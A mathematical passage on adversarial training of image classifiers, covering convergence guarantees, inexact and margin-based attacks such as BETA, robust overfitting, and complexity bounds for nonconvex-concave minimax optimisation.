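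2. The function that the envelope minimises, φ(u) + L‖u − θ‖², is strongly convex, so it exceeds its minimum by at least (L/2)D² at u = θ. Hence φ(θ) ≥ φ(θ̂) + (3L/2)D².
3. Together these give v · (θ − θ̂) ≥ LD². The step −ηv therefore points towards θ̂, even if it does not point downhill on φ.
4. Expanding the squared distance from θ − ηv to θ̂, and using ‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖ = 2LD, yields

φ_λ(θ − ηv) ≤ φ_λ(θ) − (η/2)‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖² + η²LG².

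A step against any single maximiser's gradient lowers the envelope, provided η is small compared with ‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖²/(LG²). Let Δ be the envelope's starting value minus the minimum of φ. Summing the inequality over T steps with the best fixed η shows that some visited θ has ‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖² at most 4G√(LΔ/T). Reaching ‖∇φ_λ(θ)‖ ≤ ε therefore takes at most 16G²LΔ/ε⁴ steps. With all the constants equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.6 billion steps, compared with 20,000 for gradient descent on a smooth function with the same constants.

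This is the guarantee that Danskin's theorem can support when the attack is exact. It needs no concavity in δ and no unique maximiser, but every step assumes a solution to an NP-hard problem. It also ensures only a φ-stationary point, and the constant classifier at the end of the last section is such a point.

ReLU networks do not satisfy the smoothness assumption, because their loss has kinks in θ, and a worst perturbation may fall on one. Within any region of inputs where no ReLU unit switches on or off, the network's outputs are linear in δ, so the cross-entropy loss is convex in δ and reaches its maximum at an extreme point of the region. The worst perturbation can therefore always be found at a corner of the ball or at a point where some unit is switching, and f may have a kink in θ at such a switching point. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks do not matter because they have measure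 zero and training will never land on one. This is reasonable for random points, but a worst perturbation is not random. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth losses, but the theorem still requires at least one exact maximiser.

### Inexact attacks

PGD usually stops at a local maximum or before reaching one. If the perturbation it returns has a loss of at least φ(θ) − c, the bound in step 1 weakens by c and the final inequality gains a term 2ηLc. The bound on the average of ‖∇φ_λ‖² then has an extra term 4Lc, which more training does not remove. With L = 1, an attack whose loss is 0.01 below the maximum can leave the envelope's gradient with a norm as large as 0.2.

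The difficulty is that c compares the attack with the global maximum, which nobody knows. What one can compute is how close the perturbation is to satisfying the adversary's own first-order condition. Let q be the gradient of the loss in δ at the perturbation found. The first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, is the number

FOSC(δ) = max { q · (δ′ − δ) : δ′ ∈ S }.

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no direction into S increases the loss to first order. On the ℓ∞ ball of radius r it equals r‖q‖₁ − q · δ, which takes only one gradient to compute. It is therefore a practical way to decide when to stop an attack, or to compare how thoroughly different attacks searched.

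FOSC bounds c only under an assumption about the loss. If f is concave in δ, then f(θ, δ′) ≤ f(θ, δ) + q · (δ′ − δ) for every δ′, so the loss the attack reaches is at most FOSC(δ) below the maximum.

Convergence proofs based on the criterion make the stronger assumption that f is μ-strongly concave in δ on the whole perturbation set, meaning that f + (μ/2)‖δ‖² is still concave in δ. The maximiser δ\* is then unique, and δ lies within √(FOSC(δ)/μ) of it. If f is also L-smooth in both variables, the gradient in θ that the training step uses differs from the true gradient of φ by at most L√(FOSC(δ)/μ). Since φ is then smooth, training behaves like gradient descent with an error of that size and reaches a point where the gradient of φ is of the same order.

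Without concavity, a FOSC of zero guarantees very little. In the earlier game xy − y³/3, the attack y = √x has a FOSC of zero, but for x between 0 and 1 the next descent step raises the worst-case loss. An inexact attack can also stop training. For f(θ, δ) = θδ² with δ between −1 and 1 and θ > 0, an attack that starts at δ = 0 stays there with a FOSC of zero, and the gradient in θ is also zero, although φ(θ) = θ has slope 1. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns of the same failure, where a suboptimal perturbation yields a zero direction.

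Mądry and colleagues justify using local maxima by restricting the adversary. If δ is a local maximum, it is the global maximum on some smaller set S′ around it, and Danskin's theorem applies to S′. Training then makes progress against the adversarial example that the attack found. This is true apart from the problem of ties, but S′ changes from step to step, and the loss outside it can rise.

Their own tests suggest that the shortfall is moderate on real images. The CIFAR10 network, trained against 7-step PGD, was 50.0% accurate under that attack and 45.8% accurate under 20 steps. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% under 40-step PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. In each case, the attack used in training missed a successful perturbation on about 4% of the test images, and a stronger attack might find more.

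### Maximising the wrong loss

All of this takes the loss in φ as given. Users of a classifier usually care about the number of errors, but that number is a step function of θ whose gradient is zero wherever it exists, so training uses a surrogate loss. The standard choice is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A misclassified input has p ≤ 1/2, so its cross-entropy is at least ln 2. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on the error, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

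Minimising an upper bound on the error makes sense because a low bound guarantees a low error. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this reasoning doesn't justify having the attacker maximise the bound, since the attacker can do so without causing a mistake.

Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can make the network produce either of two outputs. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first output, even though only the second is a misclassification.

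The conflict can occur only when the cross-entropy is between ln 2 and ln K, where K is the number of classes. A correct prediction has p ≥ 1/K, so a cross-entropy above ln K always means a mistake, while one below ln 2 always means a correct prediction. For ten classes, the range is 0.69 to 2.30. With two classes it disappears, which is why the problem did not arise for the linear classifiers considered earlier.

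With three classes, an attack that maximizes the cross-entropy exactly can fail to find a misclassified input within its reach, even when the classifier is linear. In an example by Robey and colleagues, the input is (0, −1), the three classes have scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the class with score −x₂ is correct. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97, but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is correct. At (0.57, −0.43) the scores are about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.92.

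Their remedy gives the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, let

M_j(δ) = (score of class j at x + δ) − (score of the correct class at x + δ).

The attacker maximises M_j over δ and over j. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes a mistake, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation found, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, similarly have the attacker maximise a lower bound on the error.

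The argument shows that cross-entropy is the wrong objective for the attacker, but the game can still be zero-sum if both players use the loss log₂(1 + exp(M)), where M is the largest of the M_j. This loss is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, so it is an upper bound on the error and a suitable objective for training. It also rises with M, so the perturbation that maximises it is the one that Robey and his co-authors want.

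Keeping the game zero-sum would also preserve the guarantee for the training step. By Danskin's theorem, the defender can treat the perturbation δ as fixed when computing the gradient, because δ maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. In the two-objective version, δ maximises a different objective, so a gradient step with δ fixed captures the direct effect of θ on the defender's loss but misses its effect through the attacker's choice of δ. The defender's loss can even jump when the attacker switches from one wrong class to another.

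### BETA

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". For an image with K possible classes it works as follows.

1. For each of the K − 1 wrong classes j, choose a starting perturbation δ_j.
2. Take a fixed number of ascent steps on M_j with a standard optimiser, projecting back after each step so that δ_j stays in the ball and every pixel keeps a valid value.
3. Return the δ_j with the largest M_j.

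The optimisation is exact over classes but not over δ. Each M_j is non-concave in δ, so finding the worst perturbation is still hard. On CIFAR10 the attack computes nine times as many gradients as PGD.

BETA works well for testing trained models. Robey and colleagues ran it on nine networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, and compared it with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that the leaderboard uses. With 30 steps and no restarts, BETA estimated robust accuracy to be 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did, and ran about five times as fast on average.

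This supports the use of margins and targets, but both ideas were already in use. With the same number of steps, an existing targeted attack, APGD-T, gave a slightly lower estimate of robust accuracy than BETA on eight of the nine networks and the same estimate on the ninth. The lower estimate is better because an attack can only overestimate robust accuracy.

### What training achieves

Adversarial training works much better than its guarantees imply. Mądry and colleagues saw the training loss on adversarial examples fall steadily, and on CIFAR10 it dropped sharply whenever they reduced the step size. The inequality for the Moreau envelope predicts something similar, since its error term shrinks with η, but ordinary training with random batches also shows such drops. They recorded the loss at the perturbations PGD found, which is a lower bound on φ.

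Robust accuracy on CIFAR10 at r = 8/255 has since risen from 45.8%, for their 2017 network, to 70.69% under AutoAttack, for the strongest network in Robey and colleagues' 2023 comparison. The older figure comes from a weaker attack, so the true improvement is probably larger than 25 points. The 2023 network still failed on nearly three in ten test images.

Lowering φ further does not always improve robustness. In robust overfitting, which Robey and colleagues trace to 2020 work by Rice and others, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first reduction of the step size and then declines, while the network keeps fitting the perturbed training images better. Because φ is an average over the training data only, a more accurate solution of the optimisation problem can be a less robust classifier.

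Robey and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the checkpoint that did best on held-out data with the last one. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR10 by several methods, including TRADES, which penalizes predictions that change under attack, and MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples. Each robust accuracy below is the lowest across their five test attacks.

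| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

PGD training lost about 4 points after its peak, while BETA training lost almost nothing. At the best checkpoint, however, BETA's advantage was small. With 20 steps, it beat PGD by 1.6 points and MART by 0.5, and it used 18 times as many gradients per attack as either.

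Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of having the attacker maximise cross-entropy. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the cause, because BETA also takes nine times as many gradient steps per attack and starts from a separate perturbation for each class. A PGD attack with as many gradient steps would be a fairer comparison. Their explanation would also be easy to test with two classes. Robust overfitting should not occur in that case, because maximising cross-entropy and maximising the margin M select the same perturbation.

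## Making the inner problem concave

The loss of a neural network is not concave in the perturbation δ. If it were, every local maximum would be global, and projected gradient ascent would find the worst perturbation to any accuracy. The hardness proofs for general games would no longer apply, and several algorithms would reach a φ-stationary point in a known number of steps. Adversarial training can use these algorithms only with a modified objective. The best-known modification subtracts a penalty on the size of the perturbation, which works for smooth networks and small perturbations.

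### What concavity adds

Even without concavity, φ is weakly convex, and training against exact worst-case perturbations reaches a stationary point of φ. Concavity adds a way to find those perturbations, but it does not make φ convex. Finding the global minimum of φ is still NP-hard in general, as Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) point out in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*.

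Let Y have diameter D. An attack whose loss is c below the maximum adds 4Lc to the bound on the squared gradient norm of the Moreau envelope, so c = ε²/(8L) is small enough to reach accuracy ε. Projected gradient ascent on an L-smooth concave function gets this close within 4L²D²/ε² steps, and a version with momentum needs about 4LD/ε. With all constants equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 40,000 steps without momentum and 400 with it. The defender still takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ descent steps, each with a new attack, so the total number of steps is of order 1/ε⁶ without momentum and 1/ε⁵ with it.

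### Strong concavity and the condition number

The bounds improve if f is μ-strongly concave in y. The maximiser y\*(x) is then unique, and by Danskin's theorem φ has gradient ∇φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y\*(x)). The condition number κ = L/μ determines how fast this gradient can change.

1. Take two points x₁ and x₂ with maximisers y₁ and y₂, and let q(x, y) be the gradient of f in y. Strong concavity at x₁ gives μ‖y₂ − y₁‖² ≤ (q(x₁, y₁) − q(x₁, y₂)) · (y₂ − y₁).
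2. Since y₁ is optimal at x₁, q(x₁, y₁) · (y₂ − y₁) ≤ 0. Since y₂ is optimal at x₂, q(x₂, y₂) · (y₂ − y₁) ≥ 0. The right-hand side of step 1 is therefore at most (q(x₂, y₂) − q(x₁, y₂)) · (y₂ − y₁).
3. By smoothness this is at most L‖x₂ − x₁‖‖y₂ − y₁‖. Hence ‖y₂ − y₁‖ ≤ κ‖x₂ − x₁‖.
4. The gradient of φ changes by at most L(‖x₂ − x₁‖ + ‖y₂ − y₁‖), so it is Lipschitz with constant L(1 + κ).

The curvature of φ can exceed L by a factor of about κ. For example, if f(x, y) = xy − μy²/2 with y unrestricted, the maximiser is y = x/μ and φ(x) = x²/(2μ). With μ = 0.01, L is about 1 and the curvature of φ is 100.

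Gradient descent on φ with exact attacks therefore takes at most 2L(1 + κ)Δ/ε² steps. Each attack by plain gradient ascent takes about κ steps times a logarithm of the accuracy, so the total number of steps is of order κ²ε⁻², up to the logarithmic factor.

### Algorithms

Two-timescale GDA removes the inner loop. Both players take one step per round, but the ascent step is much longer than the descent step. Lin and his co-authors proved that the method needs on the order of κ²ε⁻² gradient evaluations, and a rough calculation shows why. An ascent step of size 1/L closes about a fraction 1/κ of the distance to the current maximiser. A descent step of size η moves the maximiser by up to κη‖∇φ‖, so y trails it by about κ²η‖∇φ‖. The resulting error in the descent direction is smaller than the gradient only if η is below about 1/(κ²L), and with steps that short the descent takes about κ²LΔ/ε² rounds.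 If f is concave but not strongly concave, their bound is of order ε⁻⁶.

Smoothed GDA, by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, keeps the single loop and adds a slowly moving reference point z. It works on

K(x, z; y) = f(x, y) + (p/2)‖x − z‖².

1. Start from some x, y and z, and fix p > 3L, step sizes c and α, and an averaging weight β between 0 and 1.
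2. Take a descent step in x: replace x with the point of X nearest to x − c∇ₓK(x, z; y).
3. At the new x, take an ascent step in y: replace y with the point of Y nearest to y + α∇ᵧK(x, z; y).
4. Replace z with z + β(x − z), and return to step 2.

In the game xy, plain GDA spirals outwards. Adding the term (p/2)(x − z)² with z held fixed damps the spiral, and the pair settles at x = 0, y = pz. As z then moves towards x = 0, this point moves to the saddle point at the origin. The proof requires z to move very slowly. With L = 1, p = 4 and c = 1/6, α must be below 1/36 and β at most about 0.00023. The method then finds a first-order Nash point of accuracy ε in on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds, provided β also shrinks with the number of rounds.

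Inexact proximal-point methods are the fastest in theory. Each outer step moves from x to an approximate minimiser u of φ(u) + L‖u − x‖². If the minimisation is exact, φ falls by at least L‖u − x‖², which equals the squared norm of the envelope's gradient divided by 4L, so at most 4LΔ/ε² outer steps are needed, whatever κ is. Gradient descent is slower because its step size must be small enough for the upward curvature of φ, which can be as large as L(1 + κ), while the downward curvature is never more than L.

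Each outer step solves a min-max problem with objective f(u, y) + L‖u − x‖², which is strongly convex in u and strongly concave in y. Accelerated saddle-point methods need about √κ queries per step and order √κ ε⁻² queries in total, up to logarithmic factors.

If f is only concave, one can subtract (μ/2)‖y − y₀‖² for a fixed y₀ in Y and solve the resulting strongly concave problem. This lowers φ by at most μD²/2 and changes the envelope's gradient by at most D√(2Lμ). Taking μ = ε²/(8LD²) keeps the gradient change to at most ε/2. The condition number is then of order L²D²/ε², so √κ ε⁻² is of order ε⁻³.

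For a first-order Nash point, only the gradient in y must stay accurate. The subtracted term changes it by at most μD, so μ can be as large as about ε/D. This makes κ of order LD/ε and the total complexity ε⁻⁵ᐟ². *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Pan, Zheng and Li, 2026) proved that no deterministic first-order method can improve on either exponent. It also removed the last logarithmic factor from the upper bounds by carrying the inner solver's state from one subproblem to the next, so that each inner solve only has to reduce its error by a fixed fraction.

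When f is concave in y, exact first-order Nash points and φ-stationary points essentially coincide, but the rates for finding approximate ones differ. At a Nash point of accuracy ε, the loss may be εD below its maximum over y, so the point is guaranteed to be φ-stationary only to order √(LDε). Converting a rate for Nash points into one for φ-stationary points therefore doubles the exponent, and smoothed GDA's rate goes from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻⁸.

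### Upper and lower bounds

In practice, training uses random batches, so the oracle returns a noisy gradient. The usual assumption is that the noise has mean zero and variance at most σ². Some methods also reduce the variance by evaluating the same batch at two nearby points, so that most of the noise cancels in the difference between the two gradients. This variance reduction requires the batch gradients to be Lipschitz on average, a condition called mean-square smoothness.

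The table gives the order of the number of gradient evaluations for φ-stationarity, leaving out logarithms and all constants except κ.

| Inner problem | Gradients | Two-timescale GDA | Best upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Exact | κ²ε⁻² | √κ ε⁻² | √κ ε⁻² |
| Strongly concave | Noisy | κ³ε⁻⁴ | κε⁻⁴ | κε⁻⁴ |
| Strongly concave | Noisy, mean-square smooth | κ³ε⁻⁴ | κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ | κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ for small ε |
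| Concave | Exact | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻³ |
| Concave | Noisy | ε⁻⁸ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ |
| Concave | Noisy, mean-square smooth | ε⁻⁸ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ |

Most of the lower bounds date from the autumn of 2026. *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2026) raised the strongly concave bound for noisy gradients from κ^(1/3)ε⁻⁴ to κε⁻⁴ and gave the first lower bound under mean-square smoothness. In the concave case, *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proved bounds of ε⁻³ for exact gradients and ε⁻⁶ for noisy ones. *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction* (Song and Xu, 2026) then showed that the ε⁻⁶ bound still holds for methods that use variance reduction.

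Variance reduction stops helping because the strongly concave upper bounds κε⁻⁴ and κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ both become ε⁻⁶ when κ = L²D²/ε². The lower bounds are harder to transfer. As μ shrinks, the maximisers in the older constructions can leave a set of fixed diameter, so Wu and his co-authors had to build new hard functions.

These functions are chains of coordinates, and each query reveals at most one new coordinate. The defender starts at zero, and the gradient stays large until the last of its roughly LΔ/ε² coordinates has become nonzero. Wu and colleagues place a block of about LD/ε of the adversary's coordinates between each of the defender's coordinates and the next. Information must pass through each block to reach the next defender coordinate, so the number of queries needed grows to the product of the two lengths, about L²DΔ/ε³. In the noisy version, the oracle's answers also leave out the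 next coordinate most of the time.

The lower bounds for noisy gradients cover only zero-respecting algorithms, which never change a coordinate until an observed gradient has a nonzero entry there. Plain gradient methods that start at zero belong to this class, but an algorithm that rotates its coordinates at random does not. The bound of Pan and colleagues for exact gradients covers every deterministic method.

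Even when the inner problem is concave, noisy gradients require far more evaluations than exact ones. With all constants equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, the optimal order is a million evaluations for exact gradients and a trillion for noisy ones.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Concavity is more than these methods need. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition requires only that the gradient be large wherever the loss is far below its maximum:

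½‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖² ≥ μ(φ(x) − f(x, y)) for all y.

The function −½(y₂ − sin y₁)² satisfies the PŁ condition with μ = 1, although it is not concave, because its maximisers form a sine curve, which is not a convex set. An ascent step of size 1/L raises f by at least ‖∇ᵧf‖²/(2L). Under the PŁ condition, this increase is at least a fraction 1/κ of the gap between f and its maximum over y, where again κ = L/μ.

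The condition also removes the kinks in φ that make a training step go wrong. Suppose y is a maximiser at x and the defender moves by h. The gradient of f in y is zero at (x, y), so its norm at (x + h, y) is at most L‖h‖. By the PŁ inequality, f(x + h, y) is then within L²‖h‖²/(2μ) of φ(x + h), so φ and f(·, y) change by the same amount to first order. This holds for every maximiser at x, so they all give the same gradient in x.

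*Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) uses this to analyse multi-step GDA, which takes K ascent steps on y, starting from its previous value, and then one descent step on x. With K of order log(1/ε), the method finds a first-order Nash point within O(ε⁻²) rounds. For a concave inner problem, a variant from the same paper needs about ε⁻³·⁵ gradient evaluations.

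Replacing strong concavity with the PŁ condition makes the problem harder. Pan and Li (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization*, proved that every deterministic first-order method then needs order κε⁻² queries, so the √κ dependence of the strongly concave case is impossible. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, studied GDA with noisy gradients and the best possible step sizes. If the ratio between the players' steps is fixed and the steps never grow, its complexity is of order κ²ε⁻² + κ⁴σ²ε⁻⁴. The ratio must be of order κ². If it is much smaller, the method can fail to find a stationary point even with exact gradients, and if it is larger, the defender moves more slowly than necessary. A smoothed version of GDA achieves κε⁻² + κ²σ²ε⁻⁴ up to logarithms. For κ = 100, smoothing lowers the κ factor in the noise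 term from 100 million to 10,000.

It is hard to see how ordinary adversarial training could meet the PŁ condition. Nouiehed and colleagues require an unconstrained maximiser, but a perturbation has to stay in a ball. With y restricted to [−1, 1], even f = xy violates the inequality near x = 0, where φ(x) = |x| has its kink. Nouiehed and colleagues cite proofs that the condition holds for overparameterised networks, but in those proofs the variable is the network's parameters, whereas the adversary changes the input.

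### Penalising the perturbation

Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima around a single image, so the inner problem of the standard adversarial training objective is not concave. Lin and colleagues call the adversarial training of neural networks a typical nonconvex-concave problem, which is wrong for this objective.

One way to make the inner problem concave is to restrict the adversary to a finite list of m perturbed versions of the training data, with losses f₁, …, f_m. The largest of these losses equals the maximum of Σⱼ yⱼfⱼ(θ) over nonnegative weights yⱼ that sum to 1, and this sum is linear, and therefore concave, in the weights. For such problems, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues prove that smoothed GDA finds a first-order Nash point in order ε⁻² rounds if the iterates stay bounded and, at every solution, any loss with zero weight is strictly below the maximum. A classifier trained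 this way is robust only to the listed versions. If an attack on the current network generates these versions, the functions fⱼ change during training, which the theorem does not cover.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, kept the full range of perturbations and replaced the ball with a penalty. Their objective, in the Euclidean case, is

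ψ(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over δ of [ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²],

where x and y again denote an input and its label. Let L now be the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient in the input. Then ℓ − (L/2)‖δ‖² is concave in δ. If γ > L, the rest of the penalty makes the inner problem (γ − L)-strongly concave. Its gradient is (γ + L)-Lipschitz, so its condition number is at most (γ + L)/(γ − L). With γ = 2L this is 3, and twelve ascent steps close more than 99% of the gap to the maximum.

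The training loop resembles the PGD loop, but the attack starts from the clean input, uses gradient ascent on the penalised loss and needs no projection. Because ψ is smooth, the average squared gradient norm of ψ over T steps decreases at a rate of 1/√T, as in ordinary training with random batches. It decreases only to a level proportional to the error of the inner maximisation.

The price is a limit on the size of the perturbations. At the maximiser, the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, so the input gradient of ℓ equals γδ. If G bounds the length of the input gradient, then

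‖δ‖ ≤ G/γ < G/L.

For a linear classifier with weights w and the logistic loss, G = ‖w‖ and L = ‖w‖²/4, so the perturbations are shorter than 4/‖w‖. Their size also varies between examples, because an input where the loss is nearly flat receives almost no perturbation.

In exchange, training yields an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which PGD does not. For any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r, adding and subtracting the penalty shows that the loss at xᵢ + δ is at most the maximum in ψ plus γr²/2. Therefore

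φ(θ) ≤ ψ(θ) + γr²/2.

Sinha and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the adversary may move the whole data distribution as long as the average of ½‖δ‖² is at most ρ, so it can make large changes to a few inputs and none to the rest. The worst expected loss is at most ψ(θ) + γρ, and this bound is exact when ρ equals the average of ½‖δ‖² for the perturbations that attain the maxima in ψ. They also extend the certificate from the training set to the distribution it was drawn from.

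The bound weakens quickly beyond the perturbations used in training. If G = L = 1 and γ = 2, no training perturbation is longer than 0.5. The certificate adds 0.25 to ψ at r = 0.5 and 1 at r = 1. Since a misclassified input can have a cross-entropy of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the bound at r = 1 allows every input to be misclassified.

Sinha and his co-authors report that their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is about as long as other adversarial training methods take. For imperceptible perturbations, it matched or beat the heuristic defences of the time. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate AutoAttack and the leaderboards built on it.

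### Kinks and unbounded weights

A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite L exists and no penalty is large enough. For example, two ReLU units can compute |δ|, and the penalised loss |δ| − γδ²/2 has two maxima, at 1/γ and −1/γ, with a dip between them at 0. A larger γ moves the maxima closer together but never merges them. Sinha and colleagues prove that the penalised inner problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and recommend smooth activations such as sigmoids or exponential linear units.

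Smooth activations are not enough to satisfy the convergence theorem, which assumes a single L that holds for every θ in the whole space. For the linear classifier above, L = ‖w‖²/4 grows without bound as the weights grow, and a deep network has the same problem. One has to limit the weights or check during training that γ still exceeds the curvature. Sinha and his co-authors suggest checking this approximately by computing second derivatives at the training points.

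A ReLU network's loss can also have downward kinks in its parameters θ. No quadratic term makes these convex, so φ need not be weakly convex and the Moreau envelope may not be usable. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Shi and Luo, 2026) replaces φ-stationarity with a condition that makes sense without weak convexity. For unconstrained parameters, it requires some weighted average of subgradients of φ at points within distance s of θ to have norm at most ε. The paper's method uses only function values, but it still needs concavity in the perturbation. Its bound grows like s⁻⁵ε⁻⁸ in the accuracies and like d^(11/2) in the number of parameters d, a factor of 10³³ for a network with a million parameters.

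## Small perturbation sets

Sinha and colleagues make the inner problem concave by adding a penalty, which changes the objective. One can keep the standard objective if the perturbation set is small enough, because a smooth loss is then almost linear or quadratic in the perturbation, and such functions are much easier to maximise. Ostrovskii and colleagues prove how small the set has to be, assuming neither convexity in x nor concavity in y. The attack that needs the least computation in adversarial training relies on the same approximation, and training with it can collapse within a hundred batches at ordinary radii.

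### The Taylor substitute

Fix a point y₀ in Y, such as the zero perturbation, and replace f(x, y) with its Taylor polynomial of degree k in y around y₀. For k = 0 the polynomial is f(x, y₀). For k = 1 it also includes q · (y − y₀), where q is the gradient of f in y at y₀, and k = 2 adds a quadratic term from the second derivatives. Let φ̂(x) be the maximum of the polynomial over Y.

The theorem involves the Euclidean diameter D of Y and three constants. The gradient of f in x changes at a rate of at most L as x moves and at most B as y moves, and the k-th derivatives in y change at a rate of at most ρ as y moves. Suppose x is stationary for φ̂ to accuracy ε/6, measured through the Moreau envelope. Then x is φ-stationary to accuracy ε if

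LρD^(k+1)/(k+1)! ≤ 25ε²/288  or  BD ≤ ε/24.

For k ≥ 1, the theorem uses larger values of L and B to account for the polynomial's curvature. The first condition permits a diameter of order ε^(2/(k+1)), which is ε for k = 1 and ε^(2/3) for k = 2. For k = 0, it would permit only order ε², so the second condition, which permits order ε, is more useful.

The first condition comes from comparing the two envelopes.

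1. By Taylor's theorem, the polynomial differs from f by at most E = ρD^(k+1)/(k+1)!. The maxima over y then differ by at most E as well, so φ̂ is within E of φ everywhere.
2. Let u minimise φ(u) + L‖u − x‖², and let û minimise the same expression with φ̂ in place of φ. Both expressions are L-strongly convex, so each exceeds its minimum by at least (L/2)‖u − û‖² at the other's minimiser.
3. Adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves L‖u − û‖² ≤ 2E.
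4. The gradients of the envelopes at x are 2L(x − u) and 2L(x − û), so they differ by at most √(8LE). If the second has norm at most ε/6, the first has norm at most ε as long as √(8LE) ≤ 5ε/6, which is the first condition.

For k = 0 and unconstrained x, a shorter argument gives the second condition up to constants. Let g be the gradient of f(·, y₀) at x, and let v be the gradient of φ's envelope at x. Then v is a weighted average of x-gradients of f at u, each within BD of the x-gradient at (u, y₀). The x-gradient at (u, y₀) is within L‖x − u‖ = ‖v‖/2 of g, so ‖v‖ ≤ 2(‖g‖ + BD).

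In adversarial training, k = 0 means ordinary training on clean images. When BD is of order ε, this already finds a φ-stationary point to order ε, because the adversary is too weak to matter. The linear substitute permits a diameter of the same order, and Ostrovskii and colleagues call its advantage over k = 0 marginal. The order of the permitted diameter improves only from k = 2 on.

### Counterexamples and algorithms

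Step 4 turns an error of E in the function into an error of order √E in the gradient. Ostrovskii and colleagues construct games showing that the resulting limits on D are nearly the best possible. A simple game shows how the substitute fails. Let y range over [−D/2, D/2], let y₀ = 0, and for k ≥ 1 take

f(x, y) = Bxy + h(y), where h(y) = ρy^(k+1)/(k+1)! for y > 0 and h(y) = 0 otherwise.

The Taylor polynomial is Bxy, so φ̂(x) = (BD/2)|x|, and x = 0 is exactly stationary for the substitute φ̂. But at x = 0 the true objective is maximized at y = D/2, and φ has slope BD/2. With k = 1, L = ρ = 1 and B = 1/2, the gradient of φ's envelope at 0 is D/4, so x = 0 does not achieve accuracy ε once D exceeds 4ε. For larger k, taking B of order D^((k−1)/2) gives a gradient of order D^((k+1)/2), which matches the order of the theorem's bound.

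The table shows the largest diameter the theorem permits when ε = 0.01 and all constants equal 1.

| k | Substitute in y | Largest D | Order of the number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 0.0004 | ε⁻² |
| 1 | Linear | 0.004 | ε⁻² |
| 2 | Quadratic | 0.04 | ε^(−13/3) |
| 3 | Cubic | 0.12 | Intractable |

The algorithm is gradient descent for k = 0 and a form of gradient descent ascent (GDA) for k = 1. The general rate for concave inner problems, which include linear ones, is ε⁻³. Here ε⁻² is possible because the perturbation set is so small that subtracting a quadratic penalty of constant strength from the inner objective changes the envelope's gradient only by order ε, while keeping the condition number bounded.

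For k = 2 the quadratic need not be concave, but an algorithm can still find its global maximum if Y is a Euclidean ball. On an ℓ∞ ball, the usual choice for images, maximising a general quadratic is NP-hard. The method also needs higher derivatives of f. The exponent in ε^(−13/3) matches a rough count of order ε⁻⁴ descent steps, as for training with exact attacks, each needing order ε^(−1/3) steps to maximise the quadratic accurately enough. At ε = 0.01, ε^(−13/3) is about 460 million, compared with 10,000 for ε⁻².

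If f is smooth enough, letting k grow like log(1/ε) would allow a diameter that does not shrink with ε, but maximising the polynomial is intractable for k ≥ 3.

### The fast gradient sign method

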